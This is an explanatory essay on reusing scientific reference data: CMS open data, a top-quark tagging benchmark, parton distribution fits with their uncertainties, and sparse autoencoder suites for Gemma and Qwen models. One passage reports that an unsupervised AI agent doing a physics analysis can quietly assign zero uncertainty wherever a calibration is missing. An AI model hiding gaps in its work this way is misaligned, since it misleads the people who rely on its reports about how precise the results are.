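CMS measures charged particles with its tracker, which locates them precisely. It measures neutral particles with its calorimeter, which records energy in coarser cells. Two photons from the decay of one neutral pion can land so close together that CMS records them as one. Tripathee and colleagues therefore repeated each comparison with theory using only charged particles. If a disagreement shrank, the calorimeter had probably caused much of it.

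The number of particles per jet matched Herwig and Sherpa well when the team counted all particles, but moved closer to Pythia's prediction when they counted only charged ones. Making both counts was useful because anyone who had seen only the plot for all particles might have concluded that Pythia was the worst of the three.

The check on how two branches share momentum was reassuring. With all particles included, the data had too many jets just above the 10% cut-off, where a coarse calorimeter could plausibly create a surplus. With only charged particles, the data, the calculation and all three programs agreed very well.

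Tracks leave out neutral particles, and the tracker has flaws that the team also could not measure. At one small angle between the two branches, the three programs predicted a strong peak that was much weaker in the data. The team could not tell whether the detector had blurred a real peak or the programs had predicted one that does not exist.

CMS released its 2011 data in April 2016, before the paper appeared. This time it included simulated collisions that had been run through the detector model, so users could now estimate at least some of the detector's effects.

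But CMS did not simulate every process that an outsider might want to study. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure the production of the J/ψ, a particle that can decay into two muons. They found no suitable simulation for either the 2010 proton data or the 2011 lead data. Under their supervision, OpenAI's coding agent Codex set up the old CMS software and simulated 238,180 decays for the proton analysis. Nine years earlier, Tripathee and colleagues had lacked the resources for a full simulation of their jets.

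Cui and colleagues compared their 2010 cross-sections with those CMS had published. Over 39 combinations of momentum and angle, the ratio averaged 1.000, with a typical spread of about 0.2. The agreement is encouraging, but the test was not blind, because the agent had the published tables from the start and the supervisors checked its work against them. The original analysis had combined several triggers, but CMS had not published the triggers' calibrations in machine-readable form, so Cui and colleagues used a single trigger and lost about 91% of the luminosity.

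Physicists sort collisions between lead nuclei by how directly the nuclei hit each other. The agent read the configuration files from CMS's reprocessing and found that the public lead data contain only the more glancing half of these collisions. Most of the measurements in CMS's main paper on the subject concern more direct hits, so a user who hadn't read those files could have compared the data with results from a different kind of collision without realizing it.

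### What the first users asked for

Tripathee and colleagues ended with recommendations in rough order of priority. The first two asked CMS to carry on with what it was already doing, and the others asked for changes. By 2026, the record was mixed:

| Recommendation | Adopted? |
|---|---|
| Keep releasing research-grade data | Yes, though behind schedule |
| Keep a single standard list of the particles in each collision | Yes, except in the smallest format |
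| Provide worked examples that reproduce published results | Partly |
| Provide information on detector response | Largely |
| Remove unusable data | No |
| Make the software faster to work with, and appoint an official contact | Yes for the software; a forum instead of a contact |

CMS's policy is to release half of each year's data after about six years and the rest within ten. *Paving the Way for Open Data* (Hogan, 2025) reports that all CMS data from 2010–2012 and 2015 were public by mid-2025, as was half the 2016 data. Hogan expected the first 2017 data to be released that year, but in July 2026 *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Bellis, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) still described that release as in preparation.

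Worked examples took the longest. In 2017, CMS published code that reproduces the plot it had used to announce the Higgs boson, in four versions that take from minutes to weeks to run. But Tripathee and colleagues had wanted examples that also covered the steps where newcomers go wrong, such as choosing triggers, calibrating jets and calculating luminosity. Around the start of 2020, a complete example for newcomers was still at the top of the open data team's to-do list.

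In the Helsinki Institute of Physics' *On CMS open data, and numbers big and small*, Kati Lassila-Perini, who led the team, explains the delay. CMS has close to 3,000 physicists, who work in small groups that each develop their own software and procedures, so it had no common set of instructions to publish. The team had to collect knowledge from different groups and write new code, and by 2021 had a full set of tutorials. Examples stop working when something they depend on changes, so the team runs them automatically at regular intervals, which has exposed several faults.

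People who work with older data have come to value the same kind of check. Chen and Jacobs (2024), in *Archived data reanalysis*, describe how physicists returned to data from ALEPH, a CERN experiment of the 1990s. Before trying anything new, the physicists applied the exact selection from an old ALEPH paper and reproduced its result. Chen and Jacobs advise experiments to let outsiders test open data while they are still running, when people who can answer questions about the data are still around.

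CMS now provides much more material on detector response than it did in 2014. Its release of 2016 data contained over 70 terabytes of collisions and 830 terabytes of simulations, according to CERN's *CMS Releases Extensive 13 TeV Collision Data for Open Science*. CMS also provides tools for making new simulations. Calibration is the remaining weakness. Lassila-Perini and colleagues cite an outside study of the 2012 data that could not reach the highest precision because it had too little information about the detector's calibration and systematic uncertainties.

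CMS still includes the unusable data in its releases. Users get the same collisions that CMS members start from, plus a list of validated runs that they must use to filter the data themselves. This lets later users make a different selection, and Tripathee and colleagues accepted that CMS might want to keep the full files for experts. CMS has solved the luminosity problem by publishing separate tables of luminosity for each short period of data-taking.

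The newest format, NanoAOD, makes the data much easier to use. It takes up about 2 kilobytes per collision, compared with 500 for the format of the first releases (Bellis and McCauley, *CMS Open Data*, 2026). Users can read it with ordinary Python tools, and CMS has already applied many corrections. But NanoAOD leaves out the particles inside each jet, so nobody could repeat the 2017 jet study with it. Researchers who need those particles have to use a larger format or make an extended version.

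LHCb, another LHC experiment, handles the size of its data differently. Since February 2026, outsiders have been able to describe the data they want on a website, and LHCb's computers extract it. Bellis and colleagues report that users don't need to know LHCb's software, but LHCb had received only about 20 requests when they wrote.

CMS opened a public forum where its experts answer questions, instead of appointing one official contact. It held six workshops between 2020 and 2024, paused them in 2025, and then planned one for teachers and lecturers in July 2026. McCauley (2026), in *Open data from the CMS experiment at the LHC*, lists a shortage of people among the main difficulties. This was already a complaint in 2021, when many of those involved could spare only a small part of their time.

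### Did outsiders publish wrong results?

Before the release, many physicists worried that outsiders would misread the data and publish false discoveries, which the collaboration would then have to correct. About five years later, CERN reported that this had not happened.

That is good news, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. People who ran the programme wrote the report, and it does not mention any systematic check of the outside papers. A dramatic false claim, such as a new particle, would have attracted attention, but a cross-section 15% too low might not have. There were also few papers to judge, since the first came out only in 2017. Even if somebody had checked 20 papers thoroughly and found no errors, the true share of wrong papers could still have been as high as 14% (the upper limit with 95% confidence).

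The early users were also unusually careful and had a lot of help. Thaler says that his group's two papers thank about 40 experimentalists, and that audience members at his talks pointed out "rookie mistakes". So insiders caught the outsiders' errors before publication. Thaler acknowledges that the papers did not go through CMS's internal review, which is much stricter than a journal's.

Outsiders also found missing files and mistakes in CMS's own release, which the open data team then corrected. People who ask only whether outsiders can be trusted can easily overlook this benefit.

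The difficulty of using the data may have prevented bad papers, because only determined groups reached a result. That barrier is now much lower. Hogan counts more than 80 papers citing CMS open data by September 2025, mostly from small groups. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude a short description of a measurement, along with data from CMS or older experiments. The agents chose the collisions, estimated the uncertainties and wrote the report. Other agents reviewed each stage, and humans oversaw the work mainly at one point, just before the agents looked at the final result.

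Moreno and colleagues say that an expert who glanced at such a report would usually take it for the work of a junior graduate student. They present most of the analyses as demonstrations rather than scientific results, and they examined only two in more detail. They insist that experts must check any such analysis before it counts as science.

Cui and colleagues list mistakes that an unsupervised agent can make, such as assigning an uncertainty of zero, without disclosing it, wherever a calibration is missing. An incomplete release then makes the agent's report look more precise. Tripathee and colleagues had the same gap in their data but disclosed it on the first page. The first five years of CMS open data are therefore a poor guide to what will happen when many people can quickly produce a plausible analysis. Examples with known answers become more useful then, because an agent can run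 them as easily as a person can.

### A simulated benchmark: top-quark tagging

Physicists who develop machine learning methods often prefer simulated jets to real ones, because the simulation records what produced each jet. The best-known collection of simulated jets is the Top Quark Tagging Reference Dataset, which Gregor Kasieczka, Tilman Plehn and colleagues published in 2019. A fast top quark decays into three quarks that can end up in a single jet. The dataset's task is to distinguish these jets from the far more common ones that start with an ordinary quark or gluon.

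The dataset has 1.2 million jets for training, 400,000 for validation and 400,000 for testing. For each jet, it gives the energies and momenta of up to 200 particles. Everyone trains and tests on the same jets, so the scores are comparable. The best networks in the first big comparison classified about 94% of the jets correctly. With 400,000 test jets, the standard error of that score is only about 0.04 percentage points, so even small differences between networks look meaningful.

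That precision applies only to one simulation setup. All the jets come from one event generator, Pythia, and one detector simulator, Delphes, with its standard settings for ATLAS, the LHC's other general-purpose detector. In the first section's terms, this setup is one artifact, so more test jets would not reduce the error they all share.

The choice of generator matters because Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa simulate the inside of a jet differently. Tripathee and colleagues found large differences between them in the number of charged particles. A network that learns Pythia's particle counts will score well on the benchmark but may do worse on real jets. Exploiting a quirk that exists only in Pythia would even raise its score, much as matching ImageNet classes improves an image generator's FID.

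Delphes adds its own assumptions. Tripathee and colleagues rejected its standard CMS settings because they blurred the details inside jets, and a top tagger relies on those details. The ATLAS settings may do better or worse, but the benchmark can't show which because it has no jets from a full detector simulation for comparison.

Other choices make the task cleaner than the real one. The makers left out pile-up, the extra simultaneous collisions that add stray particles to a jet. In the 2010 data, more than 90% of recorded events had fewer than five collisions at once, but dozens are normal in later years. The makers also kept only jets between 550 and 650 GeV, and only those top-quark jets that contained all three quarks from the decay. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing networks, and the dataset's description lists them, but someone who sees only a table of scores will not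 know about them.

In 2024, the ATLAS collaboration tested several kinds of top tagger on jets from its full detector simulation and estimated how much their performance depended on the simulation's assumptions. The taggers that performed best also had the largest systematic uncertainties. ATLAS published the jets from this study, so developers can now measure a tagger's sensitivity to those assumptions as well as its accuracy.

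## Parton distributions: fitted functions released with their uncertainties

The event generators in the previous section rely on parton distribution functions (PDFs), which describe how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons (together called partons). Physicists fit PDFs to data, much as AI developers fit a network's weights, and most users download the result instead of repeating the fit. Since the early 2000s, the groups that make PDFs have also published estimates of each fit's uncertainty, which model zoos rarely do.

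### What a PDF is

A proton contains two up quarks and one down quark, held together by gluons, along with short-lived pairs of quarks and antiquarks. The function $f_i(x, Q)$ gives the density of partons of type $i$ that carry a fraction $x$ of the proton's momentum, as seen in a collision with energy scale $Q$. The fractions have to add up:

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 x\, f_i(x, Q)\, dx = 1$$

So if a fit gives gluons more momentum at one value of $x$, it must take that momentum from somewhere else.

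To predict how often two protons will produce, say, a pair of jets, physicists combine the PDFs with the calculated rate $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ at which partons of types $i$ and $j$ produce them:

$$\sigma = \sum_{i,j} \int\!\!\int f_i(x_1, Q)\, f_j(x_2, Q)\, \hat\sigma_{ij}\; dx_1\, dx_2$$

Theorists can calculate $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ and how the PDFs change with $Q$. They can't calculate how the PDFs depend on $x$ with the same methods, because the strong force is too powerful at low energies for their usual approximations. But the PDFs are the same for every process, so theorists can use a fit to electron-proton collisions at one laboratory to predict jets at another. Nearly every prediction for a proton collider therefore uses a published set of PDFs.

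Making a set is a lot of work. Pumplin, Stump and colleagues, in *New Generation of Parton Distributions with Uncertainties from Global QCD Analysis*, describe CTEQ6, a widely used set from 2002. They adjusted 20 numbers to match 1,811 data points from about 15 sets of measurements, and most of their functions had the form

$$x f(x) = A\, x^{a} (1-x)^{b}\, C(x)$$

at a low starting energy, where $C(x)$ is a smooth correction with three more parameters. They did not fit the strange quark at all. They set its distribution to one-fifth of the combined distributions of up and down antiquarks. The paper says so, but someone who only downloads the files gets a strange-quark curve that looks just like the fitted ones.

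A European group, NNPDF, uses neural networks in place of such a formula, so its fitted parameters are literally trained weights.

### The CDF jet excess

In early 1996, the CDF collaboration reported more high-energy jets than theory predicted at the Tevatron, a proton-antiproton collider near Chicago. In *Inclusive jet cross section in p̄p collisions at √s=1.8 TeV*, Abe, Akimoto and colleagues found excellent agreement with theory for jets below 200 GeV but a clear excess above that, where they had 1,192 events. Quarks made of smaller particles would produce such an excess, and the data fitted best if that substructure had an energy scale of 1,600 GeV.

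Abe and colleagues looked for a mistake that could explain the excess. They inspected the high-energy events one by one and found nothing odd. Recalibrating the detector would have removed the excess only if it changed jet energies by 5% at 415 GeV but by less than 0.1% between 50 and 160 GeV. In each of four statistical tests, the probability of a chance fluctuation was 1%. They also repeated the prediction with five other published PDF sets, and the excess remained every time.

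That last check was weaker than it looked because all six sets were fitted to much the same kinds of data, which did little to constrain gluons at large $x$, so they could all be wrong together (the recipe error of the first section). Abe and colleagues acknowledged that the differences between the sets did not represent the uncertainty in the underlying data. They wrote that any claim about the presence or absence of new physics was "not defensible" without a realistic way to estimate the uncertainties of the PDFs and the calculation.

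Huston, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Large Transverse Momentum Jet Production and the Gluon Distribution Inside the Proton*, then tried to explain the jets with a different gluon distribution. They put the excess at 40% for jets of 350 GeV. More than half of such jets come from quarks hitting quarks, and other experiments had measured the quarks well. The other 25 to 50% involve gluons. They added the CDF jets to a global fit, gave them extra weight, and got a prediction 25 to 35% higher at the top energies. The fit still matched the other data, with a total $\chi^2$ of 1,160 for 1,147 points. ($\chi^2$ adds up the squared differences between data and prediction, each measured in units of its uncertainty, so a good fit scores about one per point.)

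This took a large change in the gluon distribution. If a third of the jets involve a gluon, raising the total by 30% requires nearly twice as many gluons at that $x$. The other data permitted such a change, which is a sign of how little anyone knew about gluons there. Huston and colleagues claimed only that their new gluon distribution was viable, not that it was the true one.

A rival group, Glover, Martin and colleagues, concluded instead in *Can partons describe the CDF jet data?* that PDFs were unlikely to explain the excess. They could match the whole jet spectrum only by leaving out the lepton scattering data with $x$ above 0.2. The resulting PDFs fitted those data badly, with a $\chi^2$ of 20,703 for 128 points from one experiment. Huston and colleagues replied that their own fits had a $\chi^2$ of about 175 for 168 points from the same experiment, and that the other group had not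 given its gluon distribution a flexible enough shape. But Glover and colleagues had also tried changing only the gluons, and reported that they could not match the jet data above and below 200 GeV at the same time.

Two expert groups with largely the same data disagreed about whether the excess needed new physics, partly because they put different limits on the shape of one function. A user who downloaded either group's parton distributions would not have seen those limits.

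New measurements gradually weakened the case for new physics. The conference summary *Rencontres de Moriond '98* reports that DØ, the Tevatron's other detector, did not confirm the excess, and that one of the sets with extra gluons accounted for only about half of it. CDF itself kept finding similar deviations in later data, according to *Jet Production at CDF*. The directions of the jets were more informative, because substructure would change them in a way that extra gluons would not. *QCD Tests in High Energy Collisions* reports that the measured directions ruled out substructure at scales up to 2,000 GeV, including the 1,600 GeV that had fitted best.

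By 2002, the CTEQ6 fit matched the CDF and DØ jet data together, with a $\chi^2$ of 113 for 123 points. Its gluon distribution was larger at high $x$ than in earlier standard sets, and this time Pumplin and colleagues had not given the jet data extra weight. But the jet data were still the main evidence for the extra gluons, so the fit was not an independent measurement of them.

Published uncertainties would have made the 1996 result much easier to interpret. Even with jet data included in the fit, the CTEQ6 uncertainty on the gluon distribution was about 15% for $x$ up to 0.3 and rose rapidly above that. A 350 GeV jet at the Tevatron typically involves partons with $x$ near 0.4. An error band would not have settled which explanation was right, but it would have shown that the excess lay where the prediction was least reliable.

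### Error sets

Pumplin, Stump and colleagues, in *Uncertainties of predictions from parton distribution functions II*, worked out how to publish such a band in a form that anybody could use. The method has three steps:

1. Find the parameters that minimise $\chi^2$. This is the best fit, $S_0$.
2. Calculate how quickly $\chi^2$ rises around the minimum. The second derivatives form a table called the Hessian matrix, and its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters that affect $\chi^2$ independently of each other.
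3. Move along each eigenvector in both directions until $\chi^2$ has risen by a fixed amount, and save the PDFs at both points as a pair, $S_i^+$ and $S_i^-$.

With 20 parameters, CTEQ6 has 20 pairs, so users get 41 sets including the best fit. They calculate their prediction $X$ with each one, and the uncertainty is half the root of the summed squared differences:

$$\Delta X = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[X(S_i^+) - X(S_i^-)\right]^2}$$

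Here is a made-up example with three pairs, where the best fit predicts 100 picobarns:

| Pair | $X(S_i^+)$ | $X(S_i^-)$ | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 97 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 101 | 99 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 101.5 | −3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 49, the square root is 7, and half of that is 3.5, so the prediction is 100 ± 3.5 picobarns. Adding the half-differences would give 5.5, which overstates the uncertainty because the three directions are independent and unlikely to all be at their extremes together.

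Each error set is a complete set of PDFs, which makes the sets more useful than an error bar on each curve. A user who wants the ratio of two rates can calculate it with every set, and any error that moves both rates together cancels. Error bars alone would not allow this, and they could mislead users, because a gluon distribution that followed the top of its band at every $x$ would not match the data.

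The fixed amount in step 3 is a judgement. In textbook statistics, a rise of 1 in $\chi^2$ marks one standard deviation. CTEQ6 allows a rise of 100 because some of the experiments contradict each other by more than their stated errors allow. This makes its uncertainties ten times as wide. In the earlier paper, Pumplin and colleagues considered rises of 100 to 225 reasonable, which gives an uncertainty of 3.3% to 4.9% for W boson production at the Tevatron. Users who prefer another value can rescale the uncertainty, which is proportional to the square root of the allowed rise.

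### Replicas, a common interface and combined fits

NNPDF estimates uncertainty by repeating the fit many times, as *Hide and seek* (Hammou, Kassabov and colleagues, 2023) describes. For each fit, the fitters add random noise to every measurement, in proportion to its uncertainty, and fit the PDFs to the altered data. They publish all the resulting PDFs, called replicas. A user calculates a prediction with each replica and takes the standard deviation as its uncertainty. This method doesn't assume that $\chi^2$ rises evenly in both directions from its minimum. Unlike models trained on the same data with different seeds, each replica is fitted to its own altered copy of the data.

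Users can switch easily between PDF sets because the sets share a format. According to *The Structure of the Proton in the LHC Precision Era* (2017), each group used to publish its own tables with its own code, and users had to adapt their programs for every new set. CERN's PDFLIB library provided a common interface in 1993, and its successor, LHAPDF, is now used almost universally. Users can usually try a rival group's PDFs by changing a name in a settings file, which weakens the lock-in described in the first section.

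A common interface can also spread mistakes. *LHAPDF6* (2014), which presents a complete rewrite of the library, warns that users of the older version could "silently obtain incorrect results". The rewrite fixed bugs that affected people who used several PDF sets at once. It also separated the PDF data files from the software, so groups could release new PDFs without waiting for a new version of the library.

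Physicists also combine fits from different groups. *The PDF4LHC21 combination of global PDF fits for the LHC Run III* (Ball, Butterworth and colleagues, 2022) presents a joint set based on fits by NNPDF, MSHT and CT, the successor to CTEQ. A simple way to combine fits is to pool equal numbers of replicas from each. Suppose three groups predict 98, 101 and 104, each with an uncertainty of 2. The pooled replicas have a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 3.2, larger than any single group's uncertainty because the groups disagree. Treating the three predictions as independent measurements would give an uncertainty of 1.2, which is far too small because the groups fit many of the same experiments.

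Pooling therefore covers differences between the groups' methods, such as the one over the gluon's shape in 1996, but not mistakes that all the groups make. Error sets and replicas are similarly limited, because they include only the uncertainties that their makers modelled. For example, Pumplin and colleagues say that CTEQ6's error sets leave out the uncertainty in the theoretical calculations. Standard fits also all assume that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, describes all the data.

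### Fits that absorb new physics

Hammou and colleagues tested what happens if that assumption is false. They generated 4,771 artificial data points from a theory that includes a new heavy particle, then fitted PDFs as if the particle did not exist. The points simulated NNPDF's existing data and the much more precise data expected from the LHC's high-luminosity upgrade.

The new particles were too heavy to produce directly, but they changed how often a quark and an antiquark turn into a pair of leptons at high energy. Physicists use the same process to measure antiquarks at large $x$. A PDF fit could therefore hide the particles' effect by changing the number of antiquarks, unless other data ruled out that change.

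Other data did prevent it for one particle, the Z′. NNPDF investigates a dataset if its $\chi^2$ per point is above 1.5 and more than two standard deviations too high. With a Z′ mass of about 19 TeV, one of the affected datasets had a $\chi^2$ per point of 2.08, which was 2.6 standard deviations too high, so the fitters would have noticed. They would have missed a Z′ of about 32 TeV, but in that case the PDFs stayed within their error bands.

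The other particle, a W′ of about 14 TeV, went undetected. It changed some rates by more than 20%, but the fit looked as good as one without any new physics. The fitted antiquark distributions were wrong by more than two standard deviations at $x$ above about 0.2, so the published uncertainties would have been far too small.

The two particles behave differently because the Z′ affects only collisions that produce two charged leptons. Any change to the antiquarks that hides this effect spoils the agreement with data for collisions that produce one charged lepton and a neutrino. The W′ raises the rates of both kinds of collision, and having fewer antiquarks lowers both again.

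Someone using these PDFs to look for the W′ in the same data would have found agreement with the Standard Model. In the scenarios Hammou and colleagues tried, such an analysis rejected the true strength of the new effect by about 1.5 to 4.5 standard deviations. The PDFs would also have produced a false sign of new physics in the production of W boson pairs. The W′ does not affect that process, but the incorrect antiquark distributions made the prediction miss the simulated data by three standard deviations.

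Several obvious checks failed to expose the problem: looking for a fit that got worse at higher energies, adding precise measurements of W and Z bosons at small angles to the beam, and giving the suspect data more weight. The most promising check was a ratio between two processes that depend on the same partons, because errors in the PDFs largely cancel. It showed a discrepancy of just over one standard deviation in the highest energy range and could not show which of the two processes contained the new physics.

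Hammou and colleagues simulated two particles and found that present data are not precise enough for PDFs to absorb the effects of either. They expect this to become a risk with the upgrade. *Parton distribution functions and theory parameters* (2026), which gives an NNPDF perspective, accepts the concern. It reports that new physics of this kind could shift the antiquark distributions by far more than the standard uncertainties, and recommends adding low-energy measurements, which heavy particles barely affect.

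### Separating the fit from the search

One remedy is to leave high-energy data out of the PDF fit. *Tailored PDFs for New Physics searches* (Cole, Costantini and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the usual one in a simple model. Suppose low-energy data measure a PDF parameter with an uncertainty of 2, high-energy data measure it with an uncertainty of 1, and an unknown particle shifts the high-energy result by 3. (These made-up numbers illustrate the paper's formulas.) A fit to the low-energy data alone is right on average, with an uncertainty of 2. A fit to both is wrong by 2.4 on average but has a stated uncertainty of only 0.9. When physicists then compare the high-energy data with that fit, they see a shift of only 0.6 instead of 3.

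The extra data reduced the fit's published uncertainties but made the fit less accurate, so a user who chose between the two sets by those uncertainties would pick the worse one.

Leaving data out has drawbacks too. Cole and colleagues point out that cautious fits depend heavily on older experiments and must extrapolate into regions with few data. Hammou and colleagues had called it naive to exclude every dataset that new physics might affect. If an anomaly then appeared at large $x$, physicists would first have to ask whether different PDFs could explain it, as they did in 1996.

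The alternative is to fit the PDFs and the new physics together. Hammou (2026), in *Tailored PDFs for new physics searches*, simulated a particle's effects at the upgraded LHC and tried both remedies. Each recovered the new physics that an ordinary fit had hidden. *Unveiling the low- and high-energy frontier* (2026) calls joint fits the preferred option where feasible, and applies one to a wider range of data, including top-quark data.

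A joint fit can separate only the effects its makers include. The available programs are tied to particular ways of describing PDFs, and one of them covers few kinds of new physics so far. Cole and colleagues also ask whether PDFs from a joint fit are safe to reuse in an analysis that makes different assumptions about new physics. Anyone who downloads such a set needs to know which new effects the fit allowed for and which data went into it.

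## Sparse autoencoder suites

A suite of sparse autoencoders resembles a reference genome. One laboratory fits the autoencoders to a language model, and other researchers use them to name and locate what they find inside the model. Google DeepMind released one of the best-known suites, Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, and released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in 2025.

### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

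Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion weights. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. McDougall and colleagues fitted autoencoders to all three in every layer of all five models. Four layers of each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, come with a wider choice:

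| | Every layer | The four chosen layers |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per autoencoder | 16,000 or 256,000 | 16,000, 64,000 or 256,000 (also 1 million for the residual stream) |
| Target number of active latents | 10 or 100 | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Autoencoders per layer | 12 | 30 |

Each autoencoder has a second version for the chat model. The suite also includes transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output using a sparse set of latents. Other versions cover several layers at once.

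The licence, CC BY 4.0, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights if they give credit. The training text came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, which Google has not published. Alibaba likewise used in-house pretraining data for *Qwen-Scope*. Outsiders therefore have the weights of both suites but can't reproduce the training exactly.

Most users will probably follow the advice on the download page because there are so many autoencoders to choose from. For the 4-billion-weight chat model, McDougall and colleagues generally recommend 64,000 or 256,000 latents and the middle sparsity level, which exists only at the four chosen layers. If people follow this advice, their results will be easier to compare, but most of the results will come from a handful of autoencoders. The same page has text left over from the 270-million-weight model's page. Its sample code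 specifies layer 12, which is one of the four chosen layers in the smallest model but not in this one. A newcomer who copies the code will probably get an error message, which is much safer than getting the wrong latents.

### Choices that users inherit

McDougall and colleagues kept most of the training method from the first suite. Both suites use JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent has its own threshold and is set to zero below it. A pattern that appears in both suites may therefore come from the shared method rather than from anything Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have in common.

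One change penalized latents that are active too often. With a strong penalty, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words). So if a user finds no latent for a very common pattern, Gemma 3 may still represent it.

The chat versions changed more. To train the first suite, Google ran ordinary pretraining text through the chat model, formatted as if a user had typed it, so the training data included none of the model's own answers. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, suspected that this was hurting their results on a chat task. They tried training new autoencoders on real chats and fine-tuning the existing ones on chats. Both methods improved the results, and neither was clearly better.

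Gemma Scope 2 uses the option that takes less compute. It takes user prompts from two public collections, has Gemma 3 answer them, and fine-tunes the base-model autoencoders on the results. This makes the base and chat versions easy to compare. But because the chat autoencoder starts as a copy of the base one, finding that most latents are the same in both doesn't show that chat training left most of the model's concepts unchanged. The inherited latents might also leave no room for concepts specific to chats. Smith and colleagues checked this by replacing some latents with random ones before fine-tuning, and it made no significant difference to their chat task.

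Nikita Balagansky and colleagues used the first Gemma Scope to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with good results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, say they later learned privately from Google's team that every autoencoder in the suite had started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the seed, because autoencoders with identical starting weights may end up resembling each other even if the layers don't.

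McDougall and colleagues measured quality mostly on text like the training text, so users also know little about how the autoencoders perform on other material. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a smaller release, shows how much this can matter. Each of its autoencoders was trained on 50 million tokens of code and then on 60 million more, and the extra training made them worse at reconstructing the model's activations when it was thinking in prose.

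### Latent numbers as coordinates

*Qwen-Scope* gives an example in which a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Latent 6159 was highly active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. Anyone who wants to reuse this finding needs to know the model, layer, width and sparsity level, because all 544 autoencoders in the suite have a latent 6159.

A second suite for the same model gives researchers a second set of coordinates for describing its activations. *Qwen-Scope* and *REINS-SAE* both include autoencoders for Qwen3.5-2B. *REINS-SAE* accompanies a 2026 paper on steering models with refusal-related latents.

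Geneticists can convert most positions from GRCh37 to GRCh38 because both describe the same human chromosomes. A new autoencoder suite usually comes with a new language model, so researchers can't transfer labels from, for example, Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 just by renumbering them. Even when the model stays the same, a conversion tool would have to match each old latent to the most similar new one, and many old latents have no close match.

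But lost labels are easier to replace than in genetics, where annotations took decades of laboratory work. *Qwen-Scope* describes how a language model can label latents in bulk by reading texts that activate them. Experimental results are harder to replace. To show that the Chinese-language finding holds in a new suite, somebody would have to find the corresponding latent, if it exists, and repeat the test. The chat versions in Gemma Scope 2 partly avoid the problem because each latent starts as a copy of the base latent with the same number, so its old label may still fit.

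Labels can mislead even when the number is right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and discusses tests of whether one description fits several unrelated latents. It also warns that an inactive latent doesn't prove the information is absent. For example, an autoencoder may have one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". The first may not activate on "lion" because the second activates instead, which is called absorption. Anyone who uses the first latent to find words starting with L will then miss "lion" without any warning, much as laboratories missed U2AF1 mutations.

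### Do different seeds find the same latents?

A person's genome exists whether or not anyone assembles it, so later evidence can show that part of a reference is wrong. Many researchers hoped latents would be real in a similar sense, as the units a language model uses. If they are, an autoencoder trained with a different random seed should learn mostly the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose tested this with a small language model, Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the output of its sixth MLP, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair every latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did so once using the cosine similarity of the encoder weights and once using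 that of the decoder weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Two sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents. When nine were trained, each with a different seed, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Overlap fell as the autoencoders got wider and rose with longer training.

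On average, descriptions predicted the activity of the unshared latents less accurately, but many of these latents were still easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other autoencoder was active on single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that other autoencoder might not have known that the first latent was possible.

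*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) replies that autoencoders can be much more consistent. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents, reached a consistency of 0.80. But this score is the average similarity of matched latents, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents above a similarity threshold. If 60% of the latents matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80 even though two-fifths of the latents had no close match. The two results therefore differ less than 0.80 and 42% suggest.

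Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which latents come back. (Balagansky is one of the co-authors.) They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For a latent $i$ in one of them, they counted the other autoencoders that had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 and estimated its probability of reappearing as

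$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of autoencoders with a match}}{95}$$

They called a latent stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The average latent reappeared about three-quarters of the time, considerably better than Paulo and Belrose's result. The smaller autoencoders probably helped, but the models and layers also differed.

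The shares also depend on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (as in Gemma Scope 2) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (as in *Qwen-Scope*) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest type, ReLU, is by far the most stable but reconstructs activations least accurately. Its stability does not prove its latents are right, because a flawed method can find the same wrong latents every time.

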